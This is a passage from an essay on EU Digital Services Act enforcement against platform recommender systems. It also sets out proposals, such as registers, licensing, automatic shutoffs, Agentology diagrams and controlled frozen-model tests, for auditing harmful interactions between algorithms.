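The Commission has begun to penalize companies for poor risk assessments. It fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million, objecting that Temu's assessment relied on general information about online shopping. In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, Sarah K (2026) says the assessment should have examined whether Temu's own recommender amplified illegal products. In July, the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million over sales of unsafe or illegal products (Chávarri, 2026, *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*).

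In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November, the European Commission objects to a feedback loop in which the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it TikTok's feed recommends. This can cause harm when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Officials told reporters that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). TikTok can still contest the finding. The loop is between one feed and its user, so the case could succeed without evidence about interacting models.

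Two preliminary findings against Meta involve several components. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reports that the July finding on addictive design named both notifications and personalized recommendations, but naming both doesn't show whether one makes the other worse.

The second, in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), came on 3 December and concerns scam advertisements. Among other objections, the Commission says Meta failed to detect fake accounts that scammers had created to post large numbers of advertisements. This failure in one part of the service causes harm through another, but the Commission doesn't describe a feedback loop between them.

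### Do published assessments examine interaction?

Two recent analyses of the published reports show no sign of such a test. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk assessment. TikTok acknowledged that repeated exposure to similar videos could harm people even when each video followed its rules. It gave one set of ratings to a broad category that also included extended use and social comparison, and judged the remaining risk "Medium".

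TikTok's main safeguard is a set of "dispersion models", which are designed to avoid showing a series of similar videos on certain themes. But Isola found that the evidence for the Medium rating included the number of videos TikTok had removed for breaking its rules. Dispersion models deal with videos that moderators leave up, so the number of removals is evidence about moderation, not about whether the models work.

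To study how the dispersion models and the ranker interact, TikTok would need to test what happens as both adapt. The ranker might learn from strong reactions to the few sad videos that remain and score similar ones higher, which would partly undo the dispersion. Or the dispersion might deprive the ranker of the reactions that would have led it to promote sad videos.

In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) compared 12 services' latest filings on protecting minors, age checks, generative AI and scams. An assessment of interaction may still exist. Some of the 2026 documents were not yet public when Scott and Jahangir wrote on 1 December, and their search tool finds only exact words, so it could miss interaction described in other terms.

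Auditors can reject a company's reasoning. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, despite the company's arguments against site-wide age checks. An auditor could similarly fault a platform for assessing its components only one at a time.

### Registers, licences and automatic shutoffs

Other proposals start from how algorithms interact. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) uses "algorithmic collision" for harmful interactions between algorithms, especially when the people deploying them don't know what else is operating. One of its examples involves two booksellers on Amazon in 2011. The first seller's software set its price at 0.9963 times the second's, and the second seller's software set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each full cycle multiplied the prices by about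 1.266, and a book about flies eventually cost more than $23 million.

This growth is emergent in the sense used here because it would not have occurred if either seller had kept a fixed price of $40. The other seller's price would have settled at $39.85 or $50.82, depending on which seller held its price fixed.

Chiodo and Müller propose three measures. A public register would list important systems, who owns them, where they operate and how they behave. Developers or deployers would need a licence, which could require training. A regulator could revoke the licence after serious harm. Algorithms would also need monitoring that slows them or shuts them off when their behaviour changes suddenly.

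They argue that partial coverage could achieve a lot, because the number of possible interactions grows roughly with the square of the number of systems. If regulators covered 70% of systems, only 30% × 30%, or 9%, of interactions would be between two systems outside their control. This argument makes sense for shutoffs, since one bookseller could stop the price spiral alone. For a register, however, an auditor needs entries for both systems to see how they might interact. If 70% of systems were registered, only 70% × 70%, or 49%, of pairs would have both entries.

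A register might list the social app with a friend-suggestion model and a feed ranker as one recommender, which would hide the connection between the two models. With separate entries, an auditor could see that both models have the same owner and act on the same people. To find the loop, the auditor would also need to know that accepted friends supply posts to the feed, and that reactions to those posts affect later suggestions. Each entry would therefore need to list the model's inputs, outputs and sources of training data, which goes further than the proposal.

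Licensing would identify whom the auditor should question and might make engineers more alert to such loops, but it wouldn't reveal this one. A shutoff could also miss it. If the share of dieting posts rises by 0.2 percentage points a week, it goes from 2% to 10% in 40 weeks without any sudden change. Chiodo and Müller recognize that some harmful loops are slow and that people may adjust to them without noticing. A platform would need a slower check for these loops, such as the long-running holdout group described earlier.

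### Drawing the loop with Agentology

A diagram can show the connections that a register leaves out. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov developed a graphical notation called Agentology at the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS. Its structure diagrams use different symbols for deterministic software, probabilistic software and people, and different lines for passing on information, two-way communication, and coordination through a change in the shared environment.

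For the social app, an auditor would draw the friend-suggestion model and the ranker as probabilistic agents and the users as people. The auditor would connect the two models with a coordination line because they affect each other through the friend list and the interaction log. A list of messages wouldn't show this connection, since the models don't send each other any.

Agentology also has process diagrams, which show the order of events. Here, solid arrows would connect "suggest a friend", "accept", "rank posts" and "react", in that order. A dashed arrow from "react" back to "suggest a friend" would mark the feedback, labelled as either reinforcing or inhibiting the earlier step. An upward arrow would show that the steps together produce narrower feeds across the app.

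Darius and colleagues combine the notation with Fromm's classification of emergence. Feedback that only reinforces or only inhibits tends to be unstable, while a mixture can settle into a balance. Their social media example is a misread study about measles vaccination. Heated discussion in one group raises the story's rank in the timeline, which confirms the group's belief, while corrections don't get through.

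But the same diagram can describe both a stable and an unstable system. The diagram of the two cycling recommenders has the same boxes and arrows whether viewing settles or grows without limit. Darius and colleagues themselves state that feedback is necessary for emergence but doesn't guarantee it.

For the social app, the diagram would have shown the auditor which two models to test and that the test must cover both surfaces. The auditor would still need an experiment to measure how strongly each model affects the other and to determine whether users tire of dieting posts and whether the extra exposure appears only when both models learn.

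### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Records of what people watch can reveal illnesses, political views and relationships. According to Bruns, platforms argued against the access rules, saying the data were highly sensitive and researchers might handle them carelessly. Weller replied that the same platforms regularly sell such data. Selling the data is inconsistent with the platforms' argument, but the data are still sensitive.

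Researchers can often analyse data without taking it away. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency describes secure environments where researchers analyse records that stay under the control of the platform or another provider. Goanta and Iamnitchi support strict safeguards even though their own application failed. A test of interaction also needs fewer personal details than most research, since the auditor can compare totals for large groups. But when the harm affects only a small number of people, a platform might have to combine categories so that no one can be identified.

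Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Chiodo and Müller accept that most would strongly object to a register of every algorithm. They propose registering only the systems with the greatest scale and risk, and describing how those systems behave without revealing the exact mechanism. Under the EU rules, commercial interests can justify tighter security but not an automatic refusal. This compromise is reasonable for an interaction test, because an auditor needs to know which models learn from which data but not the formula inside each one.

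Cost is a harder problem. Goanta and Iamnitchi found that a university needs lawyers, data-protection officers and security specialists to prepare an application, and that most of the work of assessing applications falls on Ireland, where most of the largest platforms have their EU base. Chiodo and Müller's thresholds would put most of the burden on large companies, while smaller ones could consult the register without joining it. Live tests also have the drawbacks for users described earlier, so auditors should limit them to the few pairs of components that could plausibly cause serious harm.

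### The minimum access for a test of interaction

An auditor first needs a map of the components, like the one for hazard analysis, with each model's retraining schedule added. This map is enough to choose a pair of models to examine, such as the friend-suggestion model and the ranker.

The platform must then randomly assign users to the four combinations of learning and frozen models described earlier, and keep a separate log for each. Its own engineers can run the test if the auditor controls the random assignment and can check that the frozen models stay frozen, for example by comparing a digital fingerprint of each model's parameters at the start and end. Running two copies of each combination would require eight logs. If each log covered 1% of the users of a service with 45 million users, the test would involve 3.6 million people.

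The auditor also needs results from every surface that the two models can affect. The test needs the same duration and safety limits as a platform's own test. None of this requires the source code, the models' parameters or anyone's name.

Testing for a loop between two companies would require both to freeze their models on a shared timetable. Article 40 doesn't let vetted researchers demand such a test, even within one company. But Peers notes that a company under investigation can avoid a fine by making binding commitments to change its practices, and running such a test could be one of those commitments.
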